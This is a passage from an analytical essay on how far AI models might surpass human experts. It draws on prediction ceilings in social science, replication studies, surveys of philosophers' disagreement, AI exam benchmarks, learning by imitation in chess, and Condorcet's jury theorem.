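The last term is the part that measuring *Z* would have made predictable. The other term, which sets the chance ceiling, is the irreducible uncertainty that remains when researchers know everything they could have known at the time.

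To look for both parts, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly, and the main interviewer did not know the predictions or the grades. A girl they call Lola had a grade average of 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. The survey had not recorded these relationships. A girl they call Hennessey had an average of 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. In the survey, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. A more detailed survey could have captured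 both girls' circumstances.

Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then put a stop to this, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after the age of nine, so no survey up to that age could have recorded them.

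These explanations come from people looking back, and a helpful neighbour may seem more decisive once a child has done well. The missing facts were also mostly specific to one family, so the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. If that is typical, raising the data ceiling would require many more questions, and each new variable makes learning harder unless the number of families grows too.

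Any claimed ceiling on prediction also calls for caution. Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome is predictable or unpredictable only relative to a given set of information. Biologists could not measure the chemical marks on a person's DNA at scale until recently, and nobody can list what they will be able to measure next. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers can never know whether they have reached the true limit. Poor predictions therefore never prove that an outcome is due to chance, or that it isn't.

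### An estimate of the chance ceiling

For a few outcomes, researchers can estimate part of the role chance plays from other sources. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues did this for births in the Netherlands in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026). In a competition, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The data came from a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people to learn from, and from official registers, with about four million.

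Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91% did, and the model correctly identified 66% of all the people who had one. The organisers scored predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of these two shares, which was 0.76 for this model and 0.59 for the best register model. The share of people who had a child differed between the survey and register groups, which affects F1, but the register model also made larger errors when the organisers tested both models on the same people.

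Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child influenced births, apart from luck. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and the simulation used medical estimates to generate conceptions and miscarriages at random. It also assigned some births to failed contraception. A forecaster who knew all three facts about everyone would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey population and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the registers. These are ranges because it is uncertain how many births result from failed contraception.

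For the registers, most of the large gap between 0.59 and at least 0.88 probably comes from missing information. Very different methods, including one that used a language model, reached similar scores, and gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 training cases. The registers recorded incomes, homes and family ties, but not who wanted a child. In the survey data, a simple model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it.

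Predictions from the survey might have little room left to improve. The test covered only 395 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from 0.68 to 0.83 and overlaps the interval for the lower estimate of the ceiling, which begins at 0.81. The simulation also leaves out many chance events, such as losing a job or a partner, so the true ceiling could well be lower. But Sivak and colleagues concede that genetic or environmental data might explain some of the differences in fertility they treated as random.

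### Disagreement over the same data

Social scientists spend more time estimating effects than predicting events. Their estimates usually can't be checked against a known answer, but if experts reach different conclusions from the same data, some of them must be wrong.

In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (2022), Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reported more than 1,200 estimates. About a quarter showed a clear negative effect, about a sixth showed a clear positive one, and the rest showed neither. The organisers recorded over a hundred decisions that the teams had made, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

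Finance has better data than most of the social sciences, but its researchers disagree too. In a project led by Albert Menkveld, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on a record of 720 million trades in a European share-index future. One hypothesis was that the clients' share of trading volume had not changed over time. The data marked which trades were for clients, but *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) explains that teams still had to decide whether to use daily or longer periods, how to treat outliers and how to measure change. In the original study, the spread between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty a typical team reported for its own. The spread narrowed after teams received feedback from other researchers.

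Differences in method can produce such a spread. Suppose the clients' share was 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. A team that fits a straight line finds no trend. A team that averages the yearly percentage changes, −50% and +100%, finds growth of 25% a year. The second method is misleading here because the share ended where it began, and a more careful analyst would avoid it. Some of the disagreement among real teams presumably comes from similar mistakes, which put those teams below the data ceiling.

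In other cases both choices are defensible, as when economists studying the minimum wage compare a state with different neighbours. The data then don't determine the answer, so a model would also have to choose. If it always made the same choice, its estimates would agree with one another, but that wouldn't show they were accurate. The same is true of the finance task, where the AI agents' estimates agreed more closely than the human teams' did.

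### Findings that fail to replicate

Repeating a study with new evidence is the best available check on whether a published finding is correct. In the early 2010s, a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results in only 39% of cases (The New York Times, 2026). The same article covers SCORE, a much larger programme with 865 researchers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded SCORE partly to find out whether AI could predict which studies to trust.

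SCORE's main replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. The replications were large enough that a typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. With each paper weighted equally, 49.3% of replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 9.7% gave one in the opposite direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

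Some of that fall was inevitable, because the researchers repeated only positive findings, and lucky results are more common among those. They also repeated only studies for which they could find resources and a willing team. The figure of "half" also depends on the definition of success. Across thirteen definitions, the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication can also mean that the effect was real but depended on the original setting. Even so, someone who believed every positive finding in these journals would often be wrong and would usually overestimate the size of an effect.

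AI models could be much more accurate than the published record, but they have less room to improve on experts, who already doubt some published findings. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers had bet on whether findings would replicate. The market prices predicted the right outcome for 73% of 103 studies. A model that had learned to repeat journals' claims would have done worse than these researchers. A model could match or beat them if it learned which claims to doubt, using signs of weakness that authors don't usually point out, such as small samples and surprising results.

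The small size of the effects also helps explain why lives are so hard to predict. A factor with a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 0.10², or 1%, of the variance in an outcome. Even thirty such factors, all independent and correctly measured, would together account for only 30% of the variance (an R² of 0.30).

### When poor expert results leave room for a model

A low score for the experts is therefore weak evidence that a model could do better. The evidence is much stronger if another method has already beaten them with the same information, as statistical models did in Tetlock's study. Language models should be well suited to this approach because they can apply a base rate to thousands of questions without boredom or concern for reputation interfering. The gain would still be limited. Suppose a political scientist gives every country a 10% chance of a coup, while a model correctly gives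 half of them 2% and the other half 18%. Both are right about the average, and the model is more accurate, but it cannot predict which country in the second group will have a coup if that depends on one general's decision next spring.

The inference is also weak where the missing evidence is about what would have happened otherwise, such as employment in a state if it had not raised its minimum wage. A model could choose its comparisons more carefully than economists do, or look for errors in hundreds of earlier studies at once. But beyond a certain point, it would need more states to change their laws in ways that allow a fair comparison.

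Where data are missing but obtainable, a model could help work out what to collect. Much of the Dutch survey's advantage over four million official records came from asking people whether they planned to have children, a question demographers already knew to include. A model might find similarly useful questions that nobody has thought of, in education or crime for instance, and could draft and pilot them in days. But researchers would still have to wait six years to learn whether answers given at age nine predict grades at fifteen.

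## How much philosophers and humanities scholars know

Tetlock scored political experts by comparing their forecasts with events, but nobody can score philosophers that way. However, philosophers who give incompatible answers to a question can't all be right, so their disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. Two large surveys have measured that disagreement.

### What philosophers believe

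The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran both surveys for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. The first, in 2009, put thirty questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the results. Respondents could accept or lean towards a listed position, or give another answer. Only one position, that there is a world outside our minds and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. Atheism had 73%, and compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do, had 59%. Ethics was split between deontology (26%), which is based on duties, consequentialism (24%), which judges acts by their outcomes, and virtue ethics (18%), which starts from good character. Chalmers (2014) pointed out in *Why Isn't There More Progress in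 Philosophy?* that the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of the thirty questions.

The second survey, in 2020, had 100 questions and went to 7,685 philosophers in more countries, of whom 1,785 completed it. The organisers compared similar groups of departments in the two years. Support for compatibilism rose from 59% to 63% and for atheism from 73% to 74%, while support for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem stayed at 31%. A few positions moved more, including classical logic, which fell from 52% to 40%. But non-classical logic gained less than two points, and the 2020 form had made it easier to endorse several answers at once. Among people who took part both times, most swings were under two points.

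Neither survey used a random sample. Fewer than a quarter of those invited in 2020 responded, and most of them worked in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments. A survey that included more philosophical traditions would probably find wider disagreement.

When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to guess how views were distributed in the profession, the guesses were quite inaccurate. Any model that has learned the published results could do better, but that would show broader knowledge of the field rather than greater philosophical insight.

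### A bound on average accuracy

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Let *sᵢ* be the share of philosophers who hold answer *i*. If answer *t* is the true one, the share of philosophers who are right is *sₜ*, and

*sₜ* ≤ max(*s₁*, …, *sₖ*).

This holds whichever answer is true, so we can use it without knowing *t*. The profession's average accuracy on the question can't exceed the share of its members who hold the most popular answer, and it equals that share only if that answer is true.

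The percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 correspond to 412 philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 329 who would take only the closed box and 330 who gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. In normative ethics, 436 chose virtue ethics alone, 373 consequentialism alone and 343 deontology alone, while 589 gave other answers and 44 skipped the question. The bound depends on how we count those who did not pick a listed answer.

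| Who counts | Newcomb's problem | Normative ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Those who chose exactly one listed answer | 412 of 741 (56%) | 436 of 1,152 (38%) |
| Everyone who answered, including "other" | 412 of 1,071 (38%) | 436 of 1,741 (25%) |
| All respondents | 412 of 1,785 (23%) | 436 of 1,785 (24%) |

The lower rows count undecided philosophers as not right, which is fair as long as we don't take them to be wrong. But "other" also includes people who think the question has no correct answer, and they might be right. This doesn't change the bound for Newcomb's problem, because even if all 330 "other" respondents had said so, they would be outnumbered by the 412 who would take both boxes.

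It does make a difference in normative ethics, where "other" is the largest group. Many of its members endorsed more than one theory, so they don't accept that the theories exclude one another. If all 589 people in the group held the same combined theory and it were true, 34% of those who answered would be right. They held a variety of views, so fewer would be right.

Even if the most popular listed answer had been correct on all thirty questions in 2009, the average respondent would have been right on about 49% of them.

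### What the best philosophers might know

In *Scepticism about Philosophy*, Jason Brennan argues from this kind of disagreement that taking up philosophy will more likely than not lead to false beliefs. He concludes that an agnostic who wants true beliefs and equally wants to avoid false ones has no good reason to take it up.

Avoiding error is easier than finding the truth. Suppose exactly one of three incompatible ethical theories is true, and philosophers are asked whether each one is true. A philosopher who accepts only the true theory gets all three answers right, while one who accepts only a false theory gets one right. If a share *s* of philosophers accept the true theory and the rest accept a false one, their average score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, which is at most 59% for the philosophers who chose exactly one theory in 2020. Someone who rejects all three theories scores 67%. A model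 that rejected every theory could therefore be more accurate than the typical ethicist without having anything to teach about ethics.

The bound also doesn't limit how reliable the best philosophers can be. If taking one box is correct, 329 respondents gave the right answer, and some may have known it for good reasons. The blog post *unreliable philosophy* (2012) questions whether philosophy in general is the relevant group for judging reliability. A careful philosopher might belong to a smaller group that is usually right. But it is hard to tell who belongs to it, since philosophers on both sides of most disputes can think of themselves as the careful ones.

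Specialists' opinions are hard to interpret. In a 2020 survey, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The survey doesn't show whether this is because the arguments for God look stronger to people who study them closely or because religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

Chalmers argues that one person can know a philosophical truth from a good argument even if peers reject it. He thinks he would still know that he is conscious however many colleagues denied that consciousness exists. But a community doesn't collectively know an answer if its experts seriously disagree about it. By this standard, it would be much easier for a model to surpass the field as a whole on free will than the best expert, who may already know the answer.

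Philosophers would also be reluctant to accept a claim just because a model made it. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers' persistent scepticism about relying on expert testimony, even though they divide their work into small technical questions as if they used one another's findings. A philosopher who hears that somebody has refuted compatibilism will want to see the argument, whereas a physicist can build on a result without redoing the experiment.

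### Whether expertise protects against bias

If some philosophers are unusually reliable, training might be the reason. Many philosophical arguments rely on judgements about imaginary cases. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that critics had no evidence that training improves these judgements less than it improves other kinds of reasoning. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman then tested whether training makes the judgements more stable.

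*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The order of the cases can't affect which acts are right, but it affected the judgements of all three groups to a similar degree. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

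In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues or had already had a stable opinion.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey found the same effect on a larger scale. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% said they would turn the trolley when that question came first, but only 67% said so when it came after the footbridge question.

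In one of several replies, *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015), Regina Rini argued that philosophers and other people do different tasks in such experiments, because only the philosophers already know the cases. A philosopher may be recalling an old debate while a chemist is thinking the case through for the first time. This weakens the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the order of the cases should affect people who know both so well.

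Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood replied that the order of the cases can reasonably influence judgement. Seeing the footbridge case first might draw attention to something that is also relevant to the side-track case, such as the wrong of using a person as a means. This is a good defence of people who are new to the cases, but it is less convincing for professionals, who have usually known both for years.

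The most important limitation is that the trolley cases may be unusual. The organisers of the 2020 survey checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions for order effects. Only two pairs passed a threshold that about one would pass by chance, and one of those two was the trolley pair. These experiments also test quick verdicts, whereas much of a philosopher's skill lies in finding the weak premise in a long argument. They give good reason to distrust expert verdicts on certain moral dilemmas, but only weak reason to think that philosophical training is useless. A model that gave the same verdict in either order would be more consistent than these philosophers, but its verdict could still be wrong.

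### The dispute over progress

Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes some progress, but his central claim is that philosophers have converged on the truth about its big questions far less than scientists have on theirs. Current disagreement alone would not show this, since philosophers could be divided and still be getting closer to the truth. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). About ten of Hilbert's problems had clear solutions by 2014 and seven had partial ones, but none of Russell's has led to universal agreement.

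Chalmers thinks the immediate cause of philosophers' disagreement is that those who dislike a conclusion can almost always deny a premise without giving up much. A mathematician who dislikes a theorem can't reasonably deny the axioms. Total utilitarians, for example, reject the last of Arrhenius's five conditions. His argument still forces them to say which premise they reject and to refine their theory, so the disagreement becomes more sophisticated. If Chalmers is right, to settle the big questions a model would have to find premises that almost nobody is willing to deny, not just produce many more arguments of the usual quality.

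Philosophers agree more easily on smaller, mostly negative claims. One of Chalmers's examples is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but seems not to know the time. Even so, 24% of those who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

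In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), Eric Dietrich argues that philosophers are still struggling with the problems of the ancient Greeks and have solved none of them. He claims that Aristotle would be lost in a modern physics lecture but could soon join in a philosophy seminar. Only 4% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 said there was no progress in philosophy, while 47% said there was a little and 42% a lot. Their answers may be biased, since they have an interest in believing that their field makes progress.

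In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar distinguishes topics from questions to argue that philosophy makes progress. A topic such as mind and body can last for two thousand years while philosophers answer one question about it and move on to the next. Descartes, for example, argued that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and he took this as evidence for an immaterial soul. That argument is no longer tenable, but the mind–body problem remains open because philosophers now ask different questions under the same name. An unsolved topic is therefore poor evidence against progress, though answers may still accumulate more slowly in philosophy than in science.

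Another common defence is that solved problems leave philosophy. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics have roots in it, and each became a separate field as its methods improved. The questions that remain are bound to look unsolved. Chalmers accepts part of this but replies that the new fields often left the original questions unanswered. Psychologists have learned a lot about perception and memory without settling how the mind relates to the body. The defence also doesn't explain why these particular questions have resisted every method so far.

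The defence implies that if a model found a reliable way to answer some question about free will, people might stop calling the question philosophical, and philosophy would seem as stagnant as before.

### Four possible ceilings

How far AI models could surpass the experts depends on why the experts have failed to agree. There are at least four possible reasons, and they may differ from question to question.

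Philosophical questions may have no correct answers. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics and of parts of ontology, the study of what exists, but finds it implausible for philosophy as a whole. If there is no fact about whether utilitarianism is true, a model could still surpass philosophers in craft, or work out more fully what each theory implies. It might also find a convincing argument that there is no such fact, which would show that everyone who had taken a side was mistaken.

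There may instead be a fact that human minds can't grasp. Colin McGinn argued for this in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993). A dog can't understand physics however long it tries, and McGinn thinks that people may be equally unable to understand the answers about consciousness and free will. Peter van Inwagen supports a similar conclusion with an argument about probability. Our lack of progress on the big questions suggests that we are not far above the level of intelligence needed to answer them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were only just at that level, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that in science and mathematics we do seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions, so the coincidence may not be so remarkable.

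If McGinn is right, a model has the most room to surpass us here, but we would also be least able to follow it. Chalmers raised the possibility in 2014 that people could build artificial minds more intelligent than their own, which would build still more intelligent ones until some could answer the big questions. However, a model that learned its concepts from human writing might share our limits. If it did escape them, we might not be able to understand its answer.

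A third possibility is that our own attitudes determine the answer. On this view, whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge depends on what we would accept if we knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for long enough. There is then a correct answer, and a model could surpass philosophers by predicting it better than they can. The most a model could do is predict exactly where our reflection would end, but Carlsmith suggests that this may depend on where people start and what they happen to consider along the way. The order effects are a small example. If thinking about the footbridge first leads permanently to one view and thinking about the side track first leads to another, neither view is the uniquely correct prediction.

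Finally, anyone who does enough work may be able to find the answers. Chalmers holds that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. He thinks many of the hardest questions have answers that ideal reasoners could know but people don't yet. A model would then surpass the experts by finding arguments sooner, much as has happened in mathematics, and philosophers could learn them afterwards.

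The effort so far has been modest. The 2020 survey was meant to cover most philosophers who publish in English and hold regular posts, a group of only 7,685 people across dozens of specialisms. In a year, many copies of a model could spend more hours on one debate than the specialists in that debate have spent on it in their careers. That would help most if philosophers have overlooked good arguments, and much less if they already know the relevant arguments and disagree about the premises.

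Chalmers sees no strong reason to think either that people can answer the big questions or that they can't. He recommends working on the assumption that they can, since the only way to find out is to keep trying.

### History and literary study

The most obvious limit on historical knowledge is the evidence that survives. Livy wrote 142 books on the history of Rome, of which 35 survive. His account of the civil war between Caesar and Pompey is lost except for short summaries and what later writers took from it. A model that compared all of these texts might reconstruct the outline of his account better than any classicist has, but it could not recover details missing from all of them, however well it reasoned. Only new sources can extend that limit, and models may help to provide them by recovering damaged ancient texts.

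For more recent periods, archives often hold more letters, court records and parish registers than any historian could read in a lifetime. Even without new evidence, a model could come to know much more than the experts by reading what nobody has had time to read.

Literary scholars often have the whole text and still disagree. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* (1898), a governess becomes convinced that the ghosts of two former servants are haunting the children in her care. Some critics think the ghosts are real, while others, following Edmund Wilson, think she imagines them. The text rules out careless versions of both readings. Those who think she imagines the ghosts have to explain how she can describe one of the dead servants so accurately that the housekeeper recognises him. But each side has developed answers to such difficulties, and many critics think the story is meant to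 support both readings.

Even if someone found a letter in which Henry James said that the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* were real, the dispute might continue, because critics disagree about whether an author's intention determines what a story means. There may be no single correct reading for a model to find. A model could still be more accurate than critics on narrower points, such as how James's revisions changed the governess's account. It could also surpass them on the story as a whole by offering a reading that makes more sense of the details than theirs do, though readers of James would have to judge whether it had.

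## How far learning from human writing can take a model

The argument that models will surpass experts starts from the premise that models learn what experts have written. Broad exams are the obvious way to test this premise. But a model that only matched the written record would be no better than its sources, so the argument also needs to explain how a program that imitates people could become more accurate than they are.

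### Broad exams

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known hard exam across disciplines. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025 with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors first tried each question on the leading models of the day, and the organisers rejected any that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and expert reviewers reduced them to 2,500. The tasks include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and identifying which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

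This filter kept early scores low, at 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. By late August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the 2,158 text-only questions, 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. In September the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored about 80% on it. The two scores are not comparable, since removing faulty questions can raise a score even if the model is no better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes the new set in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

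We can infer little about the humanities from these totals. Mathematics makes up 41% of the original exam, and the humanities and social sciences together make up only 9%. If that 9% share also holds for the text-only questions, a model with a total of 55.5% could have answered none of the humanities and social science questions correctly and 61% of the rest, or all of them and 51% of the rest.

Many of the original questions are also faulty. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 as released. They corrected 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation that came with an answer, so not every corrected question had a wrong answer. After the corrections, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the whole exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.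 Part of that gain may come from the method, because the auditors used leading models' answers as one sign that a question was faulty. Their corrections may therefore favour the answers models already give.

Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, the auditors could usually decide whether the official answer was right, and they judged 37% of the answers wrong. In the humanities and social sciences, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences and computer science. The audit therefore gives no usable error rate for the humanities, even though the organisers had accepted only questions that were supposed to have one unambiguous answer.

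Even with these faults, 55% is almost certainly more than any one person could score, because the answers come from hundreds of specialists. Someone who reads Palmyrene is unlikely to know how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Models have passed every individual expert in coverage across fields, but specialists can still answer the questions they set in their own fields that a model got wrong.

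### Models on a human scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* compared models with people more directly. The underlying method places models and tests on one scale, so that a model scores higher if it does well on tests that other models do badly on. The Lab added groups of people as if they were models, using human results from earlier studies. It kept only technical and scientific tests because some common-sense tests made the average person look more capable than a specialist. Those tests are easy for people, but models used to do badly on them.

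| Group | Score | When frontier models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Specialist, usually with a PhD | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of specialists | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The strongest model in the Lab's data was GPT-5, with a score of 2.81, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The human data are limited, with only two to four results for most groups. For top performers, the Lab lists the best player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

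The main human benchmark for philosophy or history comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The test's designers estimate that specialists would score 89.8%, and leading models now exceed 90%. That is reasonable evidence that the models know what is in the textbooks, but little evidence of how well they can do research.

Models have done worse on tests of historical knowledge, though the published results tend to be for older models. One test, HiST-LLM, draws on Seshat, a databank of facts about more than 600 past societies. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Google answered between 33.6% and 46% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly. All seven are now several generations old.

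A harder test, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), appeared in April. It has 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, with an average of 27 grading criteria per question. Even the best of 18 models struggled with the complex research questions. However, the strongest current models came out later, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) noted in June that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with other models on historical tasks. When researchers do compare models with people, the people may not be experts. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) compares eight models with teenagers taking the Polish school-leaving examination, so even a clear win for the models would tell us little about how they compare with historians.

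High scores can also hide elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every version of a question right. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors involved images, so these errors matter less for writing essays than for reading a historian's photographs of manuscripts.

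### What exams leave out

Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, which make up much of the work in the humanities. A University of Sydney (2026) article objects that such exams measure task performance and not intelligence. Whether models surpass experts depends on their performance, but answering short questions is a small part of what experts do.

Some of human experts' skill is never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no one who had succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some of those people could not have listed everything that mattered. Interviewing a reluctant witness or running a psychology experiment with small children probably involves a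 lot of this kind of knowledge too.

Other evidence is on paper but not in any training data. The Vatican's historical archive has about 85 kilometres of shelves, and most of its documents are not online. A model can read them only after someone photographs them.

An exam also supplies the questions, whereas a scholar has to decide what is worth asking. In the 1960s, the historian Carlo Ginzburg was studying other trials in an Italian archive when he came across the case of a sixteenth-century miller who thought the world had formed like cheese out of milk, with angels appearing in it like worms. Ginzburg made him the subject of a 1976 book that influenced how historians write about ordinary people. Another reader of the same file might have seen only an odd heretic. No exam with an answer key tests for this judgement, so the scores don't show whether models have it.

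### Averaging out individual errors

Pretraining teaches a model to match its sources, including their mistakes, but the model can still end up better than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model to predict the next move in records of human games, without any reward for winning, and in some cases it played better than every player in the data. Versions that had learned only from players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500.

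Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the others divide equally among three different blunders. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. If it chooses moves at those rates, it plays like an average member of the group. But the user can lower its temperature *T*, a setting that replaces each probability *pᵢ* with

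*qᵢ* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. The best move has a probability of 57% at *T* = 0.5 and 84% at *T* = 0.25, and its probability approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. Every player in the group blunders sometimes, but in different positions, so the model avoids most of their individual mistakes by choosing the most popular move each time.

The method makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. If 55% of them capture a pawn that is a trap and 45% see the danger, a model at low temperature always captures the pawn, so it does worse than the average player. In the experiment, a version that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data.

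The same process can work on facts. If a few books misprint the date of a treaty, a model that gives the most common date will be right where those books are wrong. It is less clear that this helps with a research question that only three people have written about.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish averaging from two other ways a model can outdo its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalisation. Selection means relying on different experts for different questions. Suppose one historian is right 90% of the time about Rome and 50% about China, and another the reverse. If half the questions are about each subject, each historian is right 70% of the time, but a model that follows the better historian on each subject would reach 90%. Generalisation means combining what several experts know to answer questions that none of them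 could. Abreu and colleagues tested both with simulated experts and found that the diversity of the data matters. Real scholars are harder to sort by reliability, especially in philosophy, where people disagree about which experts are reliable.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majorities in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges choose independently between two answers, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is then right with probability

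*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. Take eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if six or more of them are, so we add the probabilities of exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct judges:

0.221 + 0.236 + 0.177 + 0.089 + 0.027 + 0.004 ≈ 0.75.

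The majority is right about 75% of the time, although no judge does better than 60%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, much less often than any single judge. With 101 judges, the two majority figures become about 98% and 2%. If each judge leans even slightly towards the right or the wrong answer, the majority of a large enough panel will almost always choose that answer.

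All this assumes that the judges err independently. That assumption can fail in at least two ways. On half of all questions, picked at random, the judges might all repeat one textbook, which is right 60% of the time. Or they might never copy anybody, but some questions might mislead nearly everyone. For example, each judge might have an 80% chance of being right on two-thirds of the questions and only a 20% chance on the rest. In both cases a single judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but taking a majority vote helps much less.

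| How the judges err | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | Limit for very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| All repeat one textbook on half the questions | 60% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| A third of the questions mislead most judges | 60% | 66% | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, ninety extra judges add only about 0.4 percentage points before rounding, because the majority is already right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every misleading one.

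Correlation limits numerical estimates in the same way. If *n* estimates have errors with standard deviation σ and no common bias, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Suppose a hundred economists forecast inflation, each with a typical error of two percentage points. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 0.2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the typical error of the average is about 1.0 points, roughly what four independent economists would achieve. Adding a million more economists with equally correlated errors would hardly reduce it.

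Authors rarely write independently of one another, so a claim that appears in many texts may come from a single source. In 1964 The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without calling the police. For decades, psychology textbooks repeated the story to explain why people in crowds fail to help. In 2007 the psychologists Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins pointed out that the court records did not support it. A model that judged the story by how many textbooks repeated it would have counted one newspaper report as hundreds of independent sources.

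### Joining what nobody has read together

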